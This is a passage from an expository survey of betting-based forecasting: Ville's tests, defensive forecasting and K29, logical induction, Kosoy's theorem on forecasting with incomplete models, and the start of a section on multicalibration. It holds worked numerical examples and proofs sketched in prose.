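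3. The gambler chooses a stake $s_n$, which is the number of tickets to buy. A negative stake means selling tickets.
4. Reality reveals $y_n$, and the gambler's capital changes by $s_n(y_n - p_n)$.

The gambler may not make a bet that could leave her with negative capital. With a capital of 1 and a price of 0.25, for example, she can buy at most four tickets.

Suppose the forecaster prices every bit of a copied-bit sequence at 1/2. A gambler who bets all her money on each copy being correct doubles her capital with every pair. After ten pairs she has 1,024 times her starting capital, even though the forecasts may be perfectly calibrated. Against the Bayesian mixture that stayed at 2/3, she would have about 58 times.

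A gambler who thinks the probability of a 1 is $q$ can choose her stake so that her capital is multiplied by $q/p$ after a 1 and by $(1-q)/(1-p)$ after a 0. The logarithm of her capital is then the forecaster's total log loss minus the total log loss of her own probabilities. So if the forecaster uses a Bayesian mixture, a gambler who bets on a hypothesis with initial weight $w$ can never have more than $1/w$ in capital. This guarantee doesn't cover a gambler who follows the hypothesis on some rounds and stakes nothing on the rest, but the regret bound for specialists also limits her capital, because abstaining is equivalent to staking zero.

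In 1939 Jean Ville showed that betting is as powerful as any statistical test. Suppose the forecaster takes every price from a complete model $P$, and the gambler starts with 1. If the bits really come from $P$, the probability that her capital ever reaches $C$ is at most $1/C$, so reaching 1,000 is strong evidence against the forecaster. Conversely, for any event with probability less than $\epsilon$ under $P$, some strategy ends up with more than $1/\epsilon$ whenever the event happens. Ten ones in a row have probability 1/1,024 under a fair coin, and a gambler who bets everything on a one each time has 1,024 if they occur. If an event has probability 0, some strategy makes her capital grow to infinity whenever the event happens.

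### Prices on some events only

The rules of the game refer only to the prices that the forecaster announces. *A betting interpretation for probabilities and Dempster-Shafer degrees of belief* (2010) points out that the forecaster needs no joint distribution over the outcomes, because the gambler can test the prices without one. *Prequential probability* (2009) proves that, for a very broad class of events, the game-theoretic definition of probability gives the same values as the usual one, which assumes a joint distribution.

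The forecaster does not have to set prices for bets on the data $x_n$. Vovk, in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, observes that testing the whole sequence at once would require the forecaster to assign probabilities to the data too. He prefers not to assign them, partly because the data may depend on earlier observations. In the copied-bit sequence, $x_n$ can be the first bit of a pair and $y_n$ the second.

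A payoff that the forecaster has not priced still has an upper and a lower price. The upper price is the smallest starting capital with which a gambler can guarantee ending with at least the payoff, whatever happens. The lower price is the largest amount that the payoff's owner could borrow and be sure of repaying.

Suppose the forecaster prices a correct copy at 0.99 and offers no bets on first bits. A ticket that pays 1 if the second bit is 1 then costs 0.99 when the first bit is 1, and 0.01 when the first bit is 0. A gambler needs 0.99 to be sure she can afford the ticket, so its upper price is 0.99. By similar reasoning, its lower price is 0.01. A ticket on the first bit has an upper price of 1 and a lower price of 0. These prices equal the upper and lower probabilities in the incomplete model where each copy is correct with probability 0.99. *Minimax Duality in Game-Theoretic Probability*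 (2025) studies this correspondence in general. Results about bets always translate into results about probability measures, but the reverse translation requires a minimax theorem.

The law of large numbers shows how a theorem can hold for the priced rounds alone. Let the gambler buy tickets equal to a fraction $\epsilon$ of her capital on every priced round, with $\epsilon$ at most 1/2. Her capital does not change on the other rounds, so after $m$ priced rounds it is

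$$\prod_{i=1}^m \big(1+\epsilon(y_i-p_i)\big) \;\ge\; \exp\Big(\epsilon\sum_{i=1}^m (y_i-p_i) - \epsilon^2 m\Big).$$

The inequality uses the fact that $\ln(1+t) \ge t - t^2$ for $t$ between −1/2 and 1/2. Suppose that over 10,000 priced rounds, the number of ones exceeds the sum of the prices by 500. With $\epsilon = 0.02$, the gambler's capital is then at least $e^{10-4}$, or about 403. If she divides her initial money between this strategy and its mirror image, she also profits when there are too few ones. If she also spreads it over smaller and smaller values of $\epsilon$, she can ensure that her capital grows without limit unless the average outcome on the priced rounds converges to the average price. The proof requires no assumptions about the unpriced rounds, which an adversary may control.

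### Choosing a price that the gambler cannot exploit

In 2005, Vovk and colleagues showed how to turn such a test into a forecasting method called defensive forecasting. Before the forecaster announces a price, the gambler must declare a continuous function $S(p)$, the number of tickets she would buy at each possible price $p$. The forecaster then uses a simple rule to choose the price.

1. If $S(p) = 0$ for some price $p$, announce that price.
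2. If $S$ is positive everywhere, announce 1.
3. If $S$ is negative everywhere, announce 0.

One of these cases must apply, because a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero. The gambler's gain, $S(p)(y-p)$, is zero in the first case. In the second she buys tickets at a price of 1, and in the third she sells them at a price of 0, so she cannot profit in either. Her capital therefore never increases, even if reality sees the forecast before choosing the outcome.

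If the gambler's function is $S(p) = 0.7 - p$, she buys below 0.7 and sells above it. At a price of 0.5 she buys 0.2 tickets, and gains 0.1 if the bit is 1 or loses 0.1 if it is 0. At 0.9 she sells 0.2 tickets, and gains 0.18 if the bit is 0 or loses 0.02 if it is 1. At 0.7 she stakes nothing, so the forecast is 0.7. If her function were $1.2 - p$ instead, she would buy at every price, and the forecast would be 1.

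To defend against several gamblers, the forecaster adds up their stakes. Suppose a second gambler declares $3(0.3 - p)$. The sum is $1.6 - 4p$, which is zero at $p = 0.4$, so the forecast is 0.4. At that price the first gambler buys 0.3 tickets and the second sells 0.3. If the bit is 1, the second gambler pays the first 0.18, and if it is 0, the first pays the second 0.12. The group never gains, so if no gambler can go into debt, none can have more than the group's initial capital.

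The quality of the forecasts depends on which gamblers the forecaster defends against. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) considers a test that only compares the average forecast with the average outcome. For this test, defensive forecasting uses the last outcome as the next forecast, and the two averages differ by at most $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. On the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ..., this forecaster would pass the test even though every forecast after the first is certain and wrong.

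More useful gamblers specialize in forecasts near a particular value, and bet in the direction of past errors there. Vovk and colleagues combine many of them into an algorithm called K29, after a 1929 proof by Andrei Kolmogorov. Its stake function is

$$S_n(p) = \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} K\big((p,x_n),(p_i,x_i)\big)\,(y_i-p_i),$$

where $K$ measures how similar two rounds are in both forecast and data. The forecaster looks for a price at which the past errors on similar rounds cancel out.

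For the copied-bit sequence, suppose that $x_n$ records the position in the pair and, on second bits, the value of the first. Let $K$ be positive between rounds with the same data and zero otherwise. The first time a pair begins with 1, no earlier round has the same data as its second bit, so the forecaster can choose any price for that bit, say 1/2. The bit is 1, so the error is +1/2. From then on, $S_n$ is positive at every price on such rounds, so the forecast for a copied 1 is always 1. Errors on first bits have no effect on this forecast. But the forecaster is certain after a single example, and one wrong copy would give it infinite log loss. Defensive forecasting protects against the chosen gamblers, so doing well by another measure requires choosing other gamblers.

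Vovk and colleagues tried K29 on 1,000 random bits followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which forecasts roughly the fraction of ones so far. When the zeros began, K29's forecasts fell fairly quickly. When the ones began, they rose again but slowed around 1/2, where K29 had made many of its earlier forecasts.

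### Continuity and randomization

If the gambler's stake can jump, a deterministic forecaster can lose on every round. In an example by the statistician Philip Dawid, the outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A gambler who buys one ticket when the forecast is below 0.5 and sells one when it is 0.5 or above gains at least 0.5 each round. Her stake jumps from +1 to −1, so no forecast makes it zero. If her stake instead fell steadily from +1 at 0.49 to −1 at 0.51, the forecaster could avoid losing by announcing 0.5, where her stake is zero.

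Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra let the forecaster randomize. Suppose it announces 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, and reality must choose the bit before the draw. The gambler with the jump buys at 0.49 and sells at 0.51. If the bit is 1, she gains 0.51 in the first case and loses 0.49 in the second, so she gains 0.01 on average. Her average gain is the same if the bit is 0. The forecaster can make this gain arbitrarily small by moving the two prices closer together.

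*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (Vovk, 2007) derives the randomized method from the continuous one by smoothing the gambler's stakes. When the outcomes are bits, the forecaster needs to randomize between at most two prices, which can be arbitrarily close together. Vovk also lets the forecaster place side bets against its own random number generator. These bets earn almost as much as the gambler does, so the gambler can get rich only if the generator produces results that a fair one would almost never produce.

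Sham Kakade and Foster kept the forecasts deterministic and relaxed calibration instead. Ordinary calibration sorts the forecasts into bins with sharp edges. Weak calibration requires

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T f(p_t)(y_t-p_t) \to 0$$

for every continuous weight function $f$. (Kusum uses the same kind of gradual weights for the reflective predictor.) In Dawid's example, a defensive forecaster's prices approach 0.5 from both sides, with a 1 after each price just below it and a 0 after each price just above. A bin that ends at exactly 0.5 separates the two cases, but a continuous weight treats them almost alike and finds the forecasts accurate.

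Vovk and colleagues argue that nobody who reads the forecasts to finite precision could detect the remaining miscalibration. But the miscalibration can hurt someone whose decision changes at an exact threshold. For example, if an outcome of 1 means rain, a person who carries an umbrella only when the forecast is at least 0.5 makes the wrong choice every day.

### Guarantees and rates

Perdomo and Recht derive many results from one argument. They describe the errors to be controlled as a vector $F_t$ on each round, and let the forecaster choose $p_t$ so that the new vector never points in the same direction as the sum of the old ones. The cross term in

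$$\Big\|\sum_{s\le t}F_s\Big\|^2 = \Big\|\sum_{s<t}F_s\Big\|^2 + 2\Big\langle F_t,\sum_{s<t}F_s\Big\rangle + \|F_t\|^2$$

is then at most zero. If no $F_t$ is longer than $M$, the sum is no longer than $M\sqrt T$ after $T$ rounds, and the average error is at most $M/\sqrt T$. In the cases they treat for bits, the forecaster can find $p_t$ by checking the ends of the interval from 0 to 1 and then repeatedly halving it.

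Defensive forecasting can be used to bound regret. The forecaster chooses probabilities that keep the total loss of the learner, and of every fixed action, close to what it would be on average if each bit were drawn with its forecast probability. On each round, the learner takes the action with the lowest expected loss under the forecast. No fixed action has a lower total expected loss under these forecasts, so none can do much better on the actual sequence. The regret over $T$ rounds is at most $2B\sqrt{2T}$, where $B$ is the most that the outcome can change the loss of an action. For squared loss, $B$ is 1, so the bound is about 283 over 10,000 rounds.

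This bound requires the difference between the chosen action's two possible losses to vary continuously with the forecast. The umbrella rule must violate this condition, because no deterministic learner that picks one of two actions can keep its regret sublinear against an adaptive adversary.

The method also achieves weak calibration with a total error of order $\sqrt T$ for weight functions whose slope is at most 1. To achieve ordinary calibration, the forecaster also rounds each forecast randomly to a grid so that the rounded value equals the forecast on average. On a grid with steps of 0.05, for example, 0.89 becomes 0.90 with probability 0.8 and 0.85 with probability 0.2. With about $T^{1/3}$ grid values, the total error at each value is of order $T^{2/3}$. A million rounds would give about 100 grid values, each used about 10,000 times on average, with an error of the same order. The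 guarantee is therefore informative only for values that the forecaster uses much more often than average. Perdomo and Recht cite a 2025 result by Dagan and colleagues that improves on this rate.

Some forecasting goals are too easy because a forecaster can meet them without using any data. Suppose a forecaster must name a number each day so that the temperature falls at or below it 90 per cent of the time. It can name the highest possible temperature on nine days out of ten and the lowest on the tenth. Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting does essentially this, without using the observed temperatures, and that its error after $T$ days shrinks like $1/T$.

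A forecaster designed for the worst case can also do well on ordinary data. If the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution, one can run the forecaster through them once, save the prediction rule it uses at each step, and pick one of these rules at random for each new case. For log loss and squared loss, the expected excess loss over the best of $N$ candidate rules is of order $(\ln N)/n$ after $n$ examples, which is the best possible rate.

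### Experts that react to the forecast

In prediction with expert advice, defensive forecasting matches the Bayesian mixture's regret bound of $\ln N$ for log loss. For squared loss its bound is half that, or 1.39 for 16 experts on a sequence of any length. Unlike exponential weights, the method can also handle "second-guessing" experts, whose advice depends continuously on the learner's own forecast (Vovk, 2007, *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice*).

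This is useful for partial hypotheses, because an expert can now repeat the learner's forecast wherever it has no opinion, as a sleeping specialist in effect does. To find its forecast, the learner has to solve

$$p = \sum_{i=1}^N \alpha_i f_i(p)$$

on each round, where $f_i(p)$ is expert $i$'s advice when the forecast is $p$, and $\alpha_i$ is its current share of the weight. This is the log-loss form of $S(p) = 0$.

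Such an expert can also express a range of probabilities, which a specialist cannot. Suppose one expert claims only that the probability of a 1 is between 0.2 and 0.4, and advises the point in that range closest to the learner's forecast. A second expert always advises 0.5. If the two have equal weight, the solution is a forecast of 0.45, because the first expert then advises 0.4 and the average of 0.4 and 0.5 is 0.45.

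If the claim is true, Kusum's calculation applies here too. With a list of 16 experts, the expected sum of the squared distances between the forecast and the range is at most $(\ln 16)/2$, or about 1.39. The expected number of rounds on which the forecast falls outside the range by more than 0.1 is therefore less than 139 over an infinite sequence, even if an adversary picks the probability within the range after seeing each forecast.

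Hypotheses such as "the next symbol is odd" involve more than two outcomes, so the forecaster must choose several probabilities at once and can no longer search for a change of sign. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* extends the method to such cases, and Vovk uses a minimax theorem to prove that a safe forecast still exists. These forecasts concern only the next observation, whereas Kosoy lets gamblers bet on the entire future.

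## A forecaster that no gambler can beat

In Kosoy's version of the betting game, a forecast is a probability measure over the entire sequence of observations, so gamblers can bet on events arbitrarily far in the future. She proves that for any countable list of gamblers, there is a forecaster that none of them can beat. She then designs gamblers who force the forecasts towards every incomplete model that the environment satisfies. The technique comes from work on uncertainty in mathematics.

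### Logical induction

Someone who hasn't computed the 87,653rd digit of π may be unsure whether it is a 7, although no observation of the world would help. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues point out in *Logical Induction* (2016) that probability theory does not allow this kind of uncertainty. If $A$ implies $B$, then $B$ must be at least as probable as $A$. Any true claim about π follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeys the laws of probability must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

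The classical argument for obeying those laws is that anyone who breaks them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) weaken the requirement to avoid every Dutch book. They imagine a market with a share in every mathematical sentence, worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The reasoner's probabilities are the share prices. A slow process proves theorems one after another while traders buy and sell. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trading strategy can exploit. A strategy exploits the prices if it makes unlimited profits while risking a bounded amount.

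This condition has many consequences. For example, if there is no efficient way to predict distant digits of π, the price of "the $n$th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents, because a trader could profit from any lasting deviation. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes such prices. It combines more and more traders into one and finds prices at which this combined trader would not trade. They call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical, because it wastes computing time and has poor bounds on how fast its probabilities improve.

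Kosoy (2017) observed in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* that the same principles apply far beyond logic. In *Forecasting using incomplete models*, observations, which can be random, replace proved theorems. The forecaster announces a probability measure on infinite sequences instead of prices for a finite set of sentences. The gamblers, who correspond to the traders, need not be efficient or even computable.

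### Bets and dominance

After a history $y$ of $n$ observations, the forecaster announces a measure $F_n(y)$ that gives probability 1 to the sequences beginning with $y$. A bet $\beta$ specifies an amount $\beta(\mu, x)$ for every forecast $\mu$ and every sequence $x$, and this amount must vary continuously with both. The gambler receives this amount and pays its expected value under the forecast, so her payoff is

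$$V\beta(\mu,x) = \beta(\mu,x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\mu}\big[\beta(\mu,x')\big].$$

If the forecast is right, her expected net payoff is zero. For example, if the forecast gives probability 0.2 to three ones in a row, a ticket that pays 1 if they occur costs 0.2. Its net payoff is 0.8 if they occur and −0.2 otherwise.

A gambler is a rule that chooses a bet on each round, given the observations so far and the earlier forecasts. The bet $\beta$ is also a function of the current forecast, so the rule fixes the wager in advance for every possible forecast, as in defensive forecasting.

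Bets on the distant future may stay unsettled for a long time, so Kosoy tracks the lowest and highest total payoffs still possible given the observations. A forecaster dominates a gambler if, on every sequence where the lowest total stays above some fixed level, the highest total stays below some fixed level.

The copied-bit sequence shows what dominance can achieve. After the first bit of each pair, let $p$ be the forecast probability that the second bit copies it. Suppose a gambler buys $1-p$ tickets that pay 1 if the copy is correct. Each ticket costs $p$, so a correct copy earns her $(1-p)^2$, and after $T$ correct copies she has won

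$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(1-p_t)^2.$$

She never loses money if the rule holds. A forecaster that dominates her must keep this sum bounded, which forces $p_t$ towards 1. If the sum never exceeds 5, for example, fewer than 500 of the forecasts can be below 0.9. The first bits do not appear in the calculation, so it doesn't matter who chooses them. The argument still works if the rule fails a few times, because she loses only $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is at most 1/4, on each wrong copy.

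A rival gambler thinks that only half of the copies will be correct and buys $\tfrac12 - p$ tickets. The two stakes cancel at $p = 0.75$, where the first gambler buys 0.25 tickets and the rival sells 0.25. Each correct copy then transfers 0.0625 from the rival to the first gambler. If the rival may lose at most 1 in total, she must stop after 16 copies, and the forecast for every later copy is 1.

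### Choosing a forecast

To dominate a whole list of gamblers, Kosoy combines them into one.

1. She gives each gambler a budget $b$. She scales down any bet that could take the gambler's total payoff below $-b$, and ends the betting if the total reaches $-b$. A gambler who never comes close to losing $b$ bets exactly as before.
2. Since nobody knows in advance how large a budget a gambler needs, she includes a copy of the gambler for every whole number $b$, with weight $1/b^3$.
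3. She gives the $k$th gambler on the list a weight of $1/k^2$ and adds up all the bets.
4. On each round, the forecaster announces a measure at which the combined bet cannot make a profit.

With these weights, the gamblers together can lose at most $\pi^4/36$, or about 2.71. Their combined total never rises above zero, so one gambler's winnings can't exceed the others' losses, which are limited.

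The weights give a definite bound for the copied-bit gambler. If she is first on the list and the rule holds, her winnings never exceed 0.88, so at most 88 copies can have a forecast below 0.9. If she is tenth, the limit is about 224, which allows more than 22,000 such forecasts.

In the fourth step, the forecaster needs a forecast $\mu$ that suits the gamblers' combined bet, which itself depends on $\mu$. Let $K(\mu)$ be the set of all measures that give probability 1 to the sequences on which this bet pays the most. If $\mu$ belongs to $K(\mu)$, the bet's expected value under $\mu$ equals its largest possible payout. The gamblers pay that amount for the bet, so they cannot gain on any sequence.

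The Kakutani–Glicksberg–Fan fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a $\mu$ exists. It applies because the space of measures is compact and convex, every $K(\mu)$ is convex and non-empty, and the graph of $K$ is closed. When the forecast is a single probability for the next bit, the result is the three-case rule of defensive forecasting. The theorem extends this rule to any number of outcomes, including infinitely many. (A further theorem ensures that the forecaster can make these choices in a measurable way across all histories.)

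The model "the next symbol is odd", which a specialist cannot express, is an example in which the forecaster balances several probabilities. Suppose the symbols are 0 to 3, and a gambler buys tickets on "odd" equal to the forecast probability of an even symbol. Her rival thinks that 3 has probability 0.7 and the other symbols 0.1 each, and buys tickets on each symbol equal to her probability minus the forecast. The balanced forecast gives probability 0.75 to 3, 0.15 to 1, and 0.05 each to 0 and 2. At this forecast the first gambler holds 0.1 tickets on "odd", which cost 0.9 each, so she wins 0.01 from the rival whenever the symbol is odd. If the symbols are always odd, a rival with a budget of 1 loses all of it after 100 rounds, and the forecast then gives even symbols no probability. The first gambler never bets on how probability is split between 1 and 3, so other gamblers can determine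 the split.

### Betting against forecasts outside a model

For each incomplete model, Kosoy needs gamblers who profit on average whenever the forecast lies outside the model, whichever measure in the model is true. For example, in the noisy-sensor model, each of three readings has probability at least 0.1. Suppose the forecast gives them probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. A ticket that pays 1 if the sensor gives the second or third reading then costs 0.1, but every measure in the model gives this event a probability of at least 0.2. A gambler who buys the ticket expects a profit of at least 0.1.

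The possible forecasts for three readings form a triangle, and the model is a smaller triangle inside it. If a forecast lies outside the smaller triangle, a straight line can separate it from every point in the model. That line corresponds to a bet that is worth more under every member of the model than under the forecast. In the infinite-dimensional space of measures on sequences, the line becomes a hyperplane, which the Hahn–Banach theorem guarantees exists. *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction* had already sketched a trader of this kind for each model.

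Separation requires the hypothesis to be a convex set. Suppose instead that it contains only two coins, which give a 1 with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and that the forecast for the next bit is 0.5. Buying tickets on a 1 loses money on average if the first coin is in use, and selling them loses money on average if the second is. No bet on this bit has a positive expected profit under both coins, even though the forecast matches neither.

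The gambler's bet must also vary continuously with the forecast, so Kosoy gives each gambler a tolerance $\epsilon$. If the forecast is at distance $r$ from the model, the gambler makes no bet when $r \le \epsilon$. Otherwise, the size of her bet (the largest amount it can pay or cost before the price is subtracted) is at most $r - \epsilon$, and its expected profit is at least $\tfrac12(r-\epsilon)r$. The bet therefore shrinks to zero as $r$ falls to $\epsilon$, but its expected profit is at least $\epsilon/2$ times its size. Each model needs one gambler for each of the tolerances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so a countable list of models still requires only countably many gamblers.

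### From bounded profit to convergence

The copied-bit gambler cannot lose while her rule holds, but most models involve chance, so a gambler with a positive expected profit can still lose. Kosoy shows that bad luck cannot offset the expected profit forever. The proof uses the theory of martingales, which are random quantities whose expected next value equals their current value, like a gambler's wealth in a fair game. Here the game is better than fair, because the gambler's expected profit is at least a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the amount at stake.

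Kosoy divides time into blocks that each contain a set amount of betting. After $k$ blocks the gambler's expected profit is at least $\alpha k$. By the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the probability that her actual profit is more than $k^{3/4}$ below $\alpha k$ is at most $e^{-\sqrt{k}/18}$. These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 this happens for only finitely many $k$. Since $\alpha k$ grows faster than $k^{3/4}$, her profit grows without limit if the total amount of betting does.

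That outcome would contradict dominance, because her losses stay bounded with probability 1 and a dominant forecaster must then keep her profits bounded too. The total amount she bets must therefore be finite, so her bets shrink to zero. This means that, in the limit, the forecast is no farther from the model than her tolerance. Since this holds for every tolerance, the forecast converges to the model.

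The term $\alpha k$ can take a long time to exceed $k^{3/4}$. For a tolerance of 0.1, the construction gives $\alpha = 0.025$, and $\alpha k$ is larger only after 2.56 million blocks.

A gambler who bets every round on an observation 1,000 steps ahead would have 1,000 bets open at once, and her possible losses could exceed any budget before the first bet settled. Kosoy's gamblers therefore place a new bet only when the highest and lowest totals still possible differ by at most 1. A forecaster cannot exploit these pauses indefinitely, because every pause requires new bets, which add to the total that has to stay finite.

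### The convergence theorem

Let $\mathcal H$ be a countable collection of incomplete models. For each model $M$ in $\mathcal H$ and each $n$, let $M_n$ be a regular upper bound, which assigns to each history of length $n$ a set of measures that includes what $M$ implies about the future. Kosoy's Theorem 1 states that there is a single forecaster $F$ such that, for every $M$ in $\mathcal H$ and every measure $\mu$ in $M$,

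$$\lim_{n\to\infty} d^{\,n}_{KR}\big(F_n(x_{:n}),\,M_n(x_{:n})\big) = 0$$

for all sequences $x$ except a set with probability 0 under $\mu$. Here $x_{:n}$ is the first $n$ observations, and the distance from a forecast to a set is its distance to the closest measures in the set. The observations can come from any compact space, such as a finite set or a bounded range of temperatures.

The symbol $d_{KR}$ stands for the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance. Given a way of measuring the distance between two sequences, it is the largest difference between the expected values that two measures assign to the same function $f$:

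$$d_{KR}(\mu,\nu) = \sup_f\big(\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]-\mathbb{E}_\nu[f]\big).$$

The supremum is over functions whose largest absolute value and steepest slope add up to at most 1. Two measures are therefore close if a small rearrangement of probability turns one into the other. For example, a forecast that assigns probability 1 to 20.001 degrees is close to one that assigns probability 1 to 20 degrees.

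If the distance between sequences were defined the same way at every step, even an absurd forecast would converge, and the theorem would be trivial. Suppose two sequences that first differ at position $m$ are at distance $2^{-m}$. After 100 observations, the forecast and the truth both give probability 1 to sequences that begin with those observations, and all such sequences are within $2^{-100}$ of each other. Kosoy therefore rescales the distance at every step. For the copied-bit sequence, she measures positions from the present, so after $n$ observations, two sequences that first differ at position $n+k$ are at distance $2^{-k}$.

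This choice determines how much each part of the future counts. If the forecast is off by 0.5 for an event that depends only on the next bit, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance is at least 0.33. If the event depends only on the bit ten places later, the same error guarantees a distance of only about 0.0005. The theorem still implies that the forecast becomes accurate for every fixed $k$. In the copied-bit sequence, the forecast probability that the copy $k$ pairs ahead will be correct converges to 1, but forecasts for distant copies may take much longer to become accurate.

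Because the theorem allows any sequence of distances, we can fix horizons $h_n$ in advance, for example $h_n = 2^n$, and say that two sequences are at distance 1 if they differ anywhere in the next $h_n$ bits. The forecast then becomes accurate for all events within the horizon at once, including the event that every copy in the next $2^n$ bits is correct. But the forecaster depends on the distances, so different horizons may require different forecasts.

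### Comparison with merging of opinions

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the merging-of-opinions theorem in 1962. It requires the forecaster to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true measure. A Bayesian mixture meets this condition if it gives the true measure a positive weight. With probability 1, the total variation distance between such a mixture's forecast and the true conditional measure converges to zero. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two measures give to the same event, including events about the whole infinite future.

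This convergence is stronger than Kosoy's. Suppose a coin has bias 0.3, and after $n$ flips the forecaster predicts independent flips with bias $0.3 + 1/n$. If positions are counted from the present, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance to the truth shrinks to zero, but the total variation distance stays at 1 because the two measures assign probability 1 to different long-run fractions of ones. *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction* adds that the time a Bayesian agent needs to learn does not depend on its goals, which makes merging attractive for long-term planning.

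In return, Kosoy's theorem doesn't require the true measure to be in the class, only to satisfy some model there.

When she first posted the theorem on a forum, she left open whether the forecasts could also converge to the models in total variation, and she doesn't return to the question in her paper. They can when each observation has finitely many possible values, by an argument that upgrades the forecasts from Theorem 1.

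1. Take the first $n$ models on the list, and assign each of them a tolerance from the list 1, 1/2, ..., 1/$n$. After a given history, suppose that no measure is within its assigned tolerance of every model in total variation. Then for some finite horizon, no measure meets the tolerances even for events within that horizon. (Otherwise there would be measures that met them for longer and longer horizons, and by compactness some limit of these measures would meet them for the entire future.)
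2. There are only finitely many histories of length $n$ and finitely many ways to assign the tolerances, so a single horizon $h_n$ is long enough for all of them.
3. Run Kosoy's forecaster with a distance that controls total variation over the next $h_n$ observations. On each round, find how far its forecast is from each of the first $n$ models within the horizon, and round each result up to the next tolerance on the list.
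4. The forecast meets these tolerances within the horizon, so by the first step some measure meets them for the entire future. Announce that measure instead.

As the original forecasts converge, the tolerances for the true models shrink to zero, so the new forecasts converge in total variation. The argument does not cover continuous observations, because closeness in the Kantorovich–Rubinstein sense doesn't guarantee total-variation accuracy even for the next observation. For example, a forecast of 20.001 degrees and a true value of 20 are at the maximum distance in total variation.

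### What the theorem leaves out

MIRI announced the result in *New paper* and highlighted that incomplete models let an agent make predictions about environments at least as complex as itself. The theorem supports this in one sense, because the true measure can be any member of a model, however complicated. But Kosoy's paper sets aside how much computation forecasting takes, so the theorem does not show that an agent with limited computing power could produce the forecasts.

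It also concerns a forecaster that observes but does not act. *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction* proposed that an agent could choose the policy with the highest expected utility according to the market's forecasts. The agent would need to know what would happen under policies it is not following, but its observations may never settle bets about them. The post notes that the agent would have to explore, and that testing a policy over the full planning horizon would defeat the purpose of long-term planning.

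A countable collection can be enough even when there are uncountably many hypotheses. For example, uncountably many intervals could contain the probability of the next bit, but a learner needs only those with rational endpoints. If the true interval has irrational endpoints, every slightly wider interval with rational endpoints also contains the probability. The next-bit forecasts approach each of these wider intervals, so they also approach the true interval.

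The lack of a convergence rate is more serious. Dominance guarantees that a gambler's winnings are bounded on each sequence, but in general the bound can depend on the sequence, since a gambler with an early run of bad luck needs a larger budget. So a user cannot work out from the theorem when the forecasts have become reliable. Kusum's explicit bound partly solves this problem for rules that specify an interval for the next bit's probability, but it relies on a reflective oracle.

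Computing the forecasts is also hard. *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers*, an informal note, compares the method with Bayesian inference, which is efficient for a modest number of efficient hypotheses. By contrast, the forecaster has to find a fixed point even with a modest number of efficient gamblers. The note points out that this problem is often PPAD-equivalent, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm.

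The note proposes a way to avoid this problem when each gambler's bet is minus the gradient of a convex function $g$ of the forecast. The combined bet then has the same form, and any forecast that minimizes the combined function is safe. Minimizing a convex function is usually much easier than finding a general fixed point. The copied-bit gambler has $g(p) = \tfrac12(1-p)^2$, and her rival has $g(p) = \tfrac12(p-\tfrac12)^2$. The sum of these functions is smallest at 0.75, the forecast at which the two gamblers' stakes cancelled.

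For a general incomplete model, the natural choice of $g$ is a convex function of the forecast's distance from the model. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein distance is not differentiable, so *On the computational feasibility of forecasting using gamblers* suggests either smoothing it or allowing gamblers to have several acceptable bets at the same forecast. The budgets create another difficulty, which the note does not address. When a budget is nearly exhausted, the factor that scales down a bet depends on the current forecast, and a gradient multiplied by such a factor is generally no longer a gradient.

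## Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability

Kosoy's forecaster learns every true model on its list, but her theorem gives no rate, and the forecasts are hard to compute. Multicalibration is a narrower guarantee that comes with bounds on data and computing time. The user chooses a collection of groups in advance, and the forecasts must be calibrated within each one.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, introduced multicalibration as a standard of fairness. In one of their examples, a lender estimates each applicant's chance of repaying a mortgage. In a community where few people repay, the lender might give everyone the same low forecast. These forecasts can be perfectly calibrated for the community as a whole, yet they harm the members who would repay. If a simple rule can identify those members from the lender's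 data, multicalibration requires accurate forecasts for them too.

### The definition

Each individual $i$ has a probability $p_i^*$ of a positive outcome, such as repaying. A predictor is a function that assigns each individual a forecast $p_i$ based on recorded data. Let $\mathcal C$ be a collection of groups, which may overlap. The predictor is multicalibrated with tolerance $\alpha$ if

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,p_i^* - v \;\big|\; i\in S,\; p_i = v\,\big]\Big| \le \alpha$$

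for every group $S$ in $\mathcal C$ and every forecast value $v$. The original definition ignores up to a fraction $\alpha$ of each group, because some forecast values may apply to too few people to check. Nobody observes $p_i^*$, but the fraction of positive outcomes among many people with the same forecast is a good estimate of its average.

Multi-accuracy is a weaker condition that requires only that the average forecast in each group be correct. Suppose everyone in a group has a 1/2 probability of the outcome, and a predictor forecasts 1 for half of them and 0 for the other half. The average forecast is correct, but neither forecast is calibrated.

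A constant forecast of 1/2 can be calibrated on a copied-bit sequence, but it is not multicalibrated for groups that separate the copies of 1 from the copies of 0, because it is off by 1/2 in each group. A group resembles the set of rounds on which a specialist is awake, except that it has no forecast attached.

### Correcting a predictor

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an algorithm that finds miscalibrated categories and corrects them one at a time.

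1. Start with a forecast of 1/2 for everyone, or with the forecasts of an existing predictor.
2. Divide the interval from 0 to 1 into bins of width $\lambda$. A category consists of the members of one group whose forecasts fall in one bin. Ignore any category that contains less than a fraction $\alpha\lambda$ of its group.
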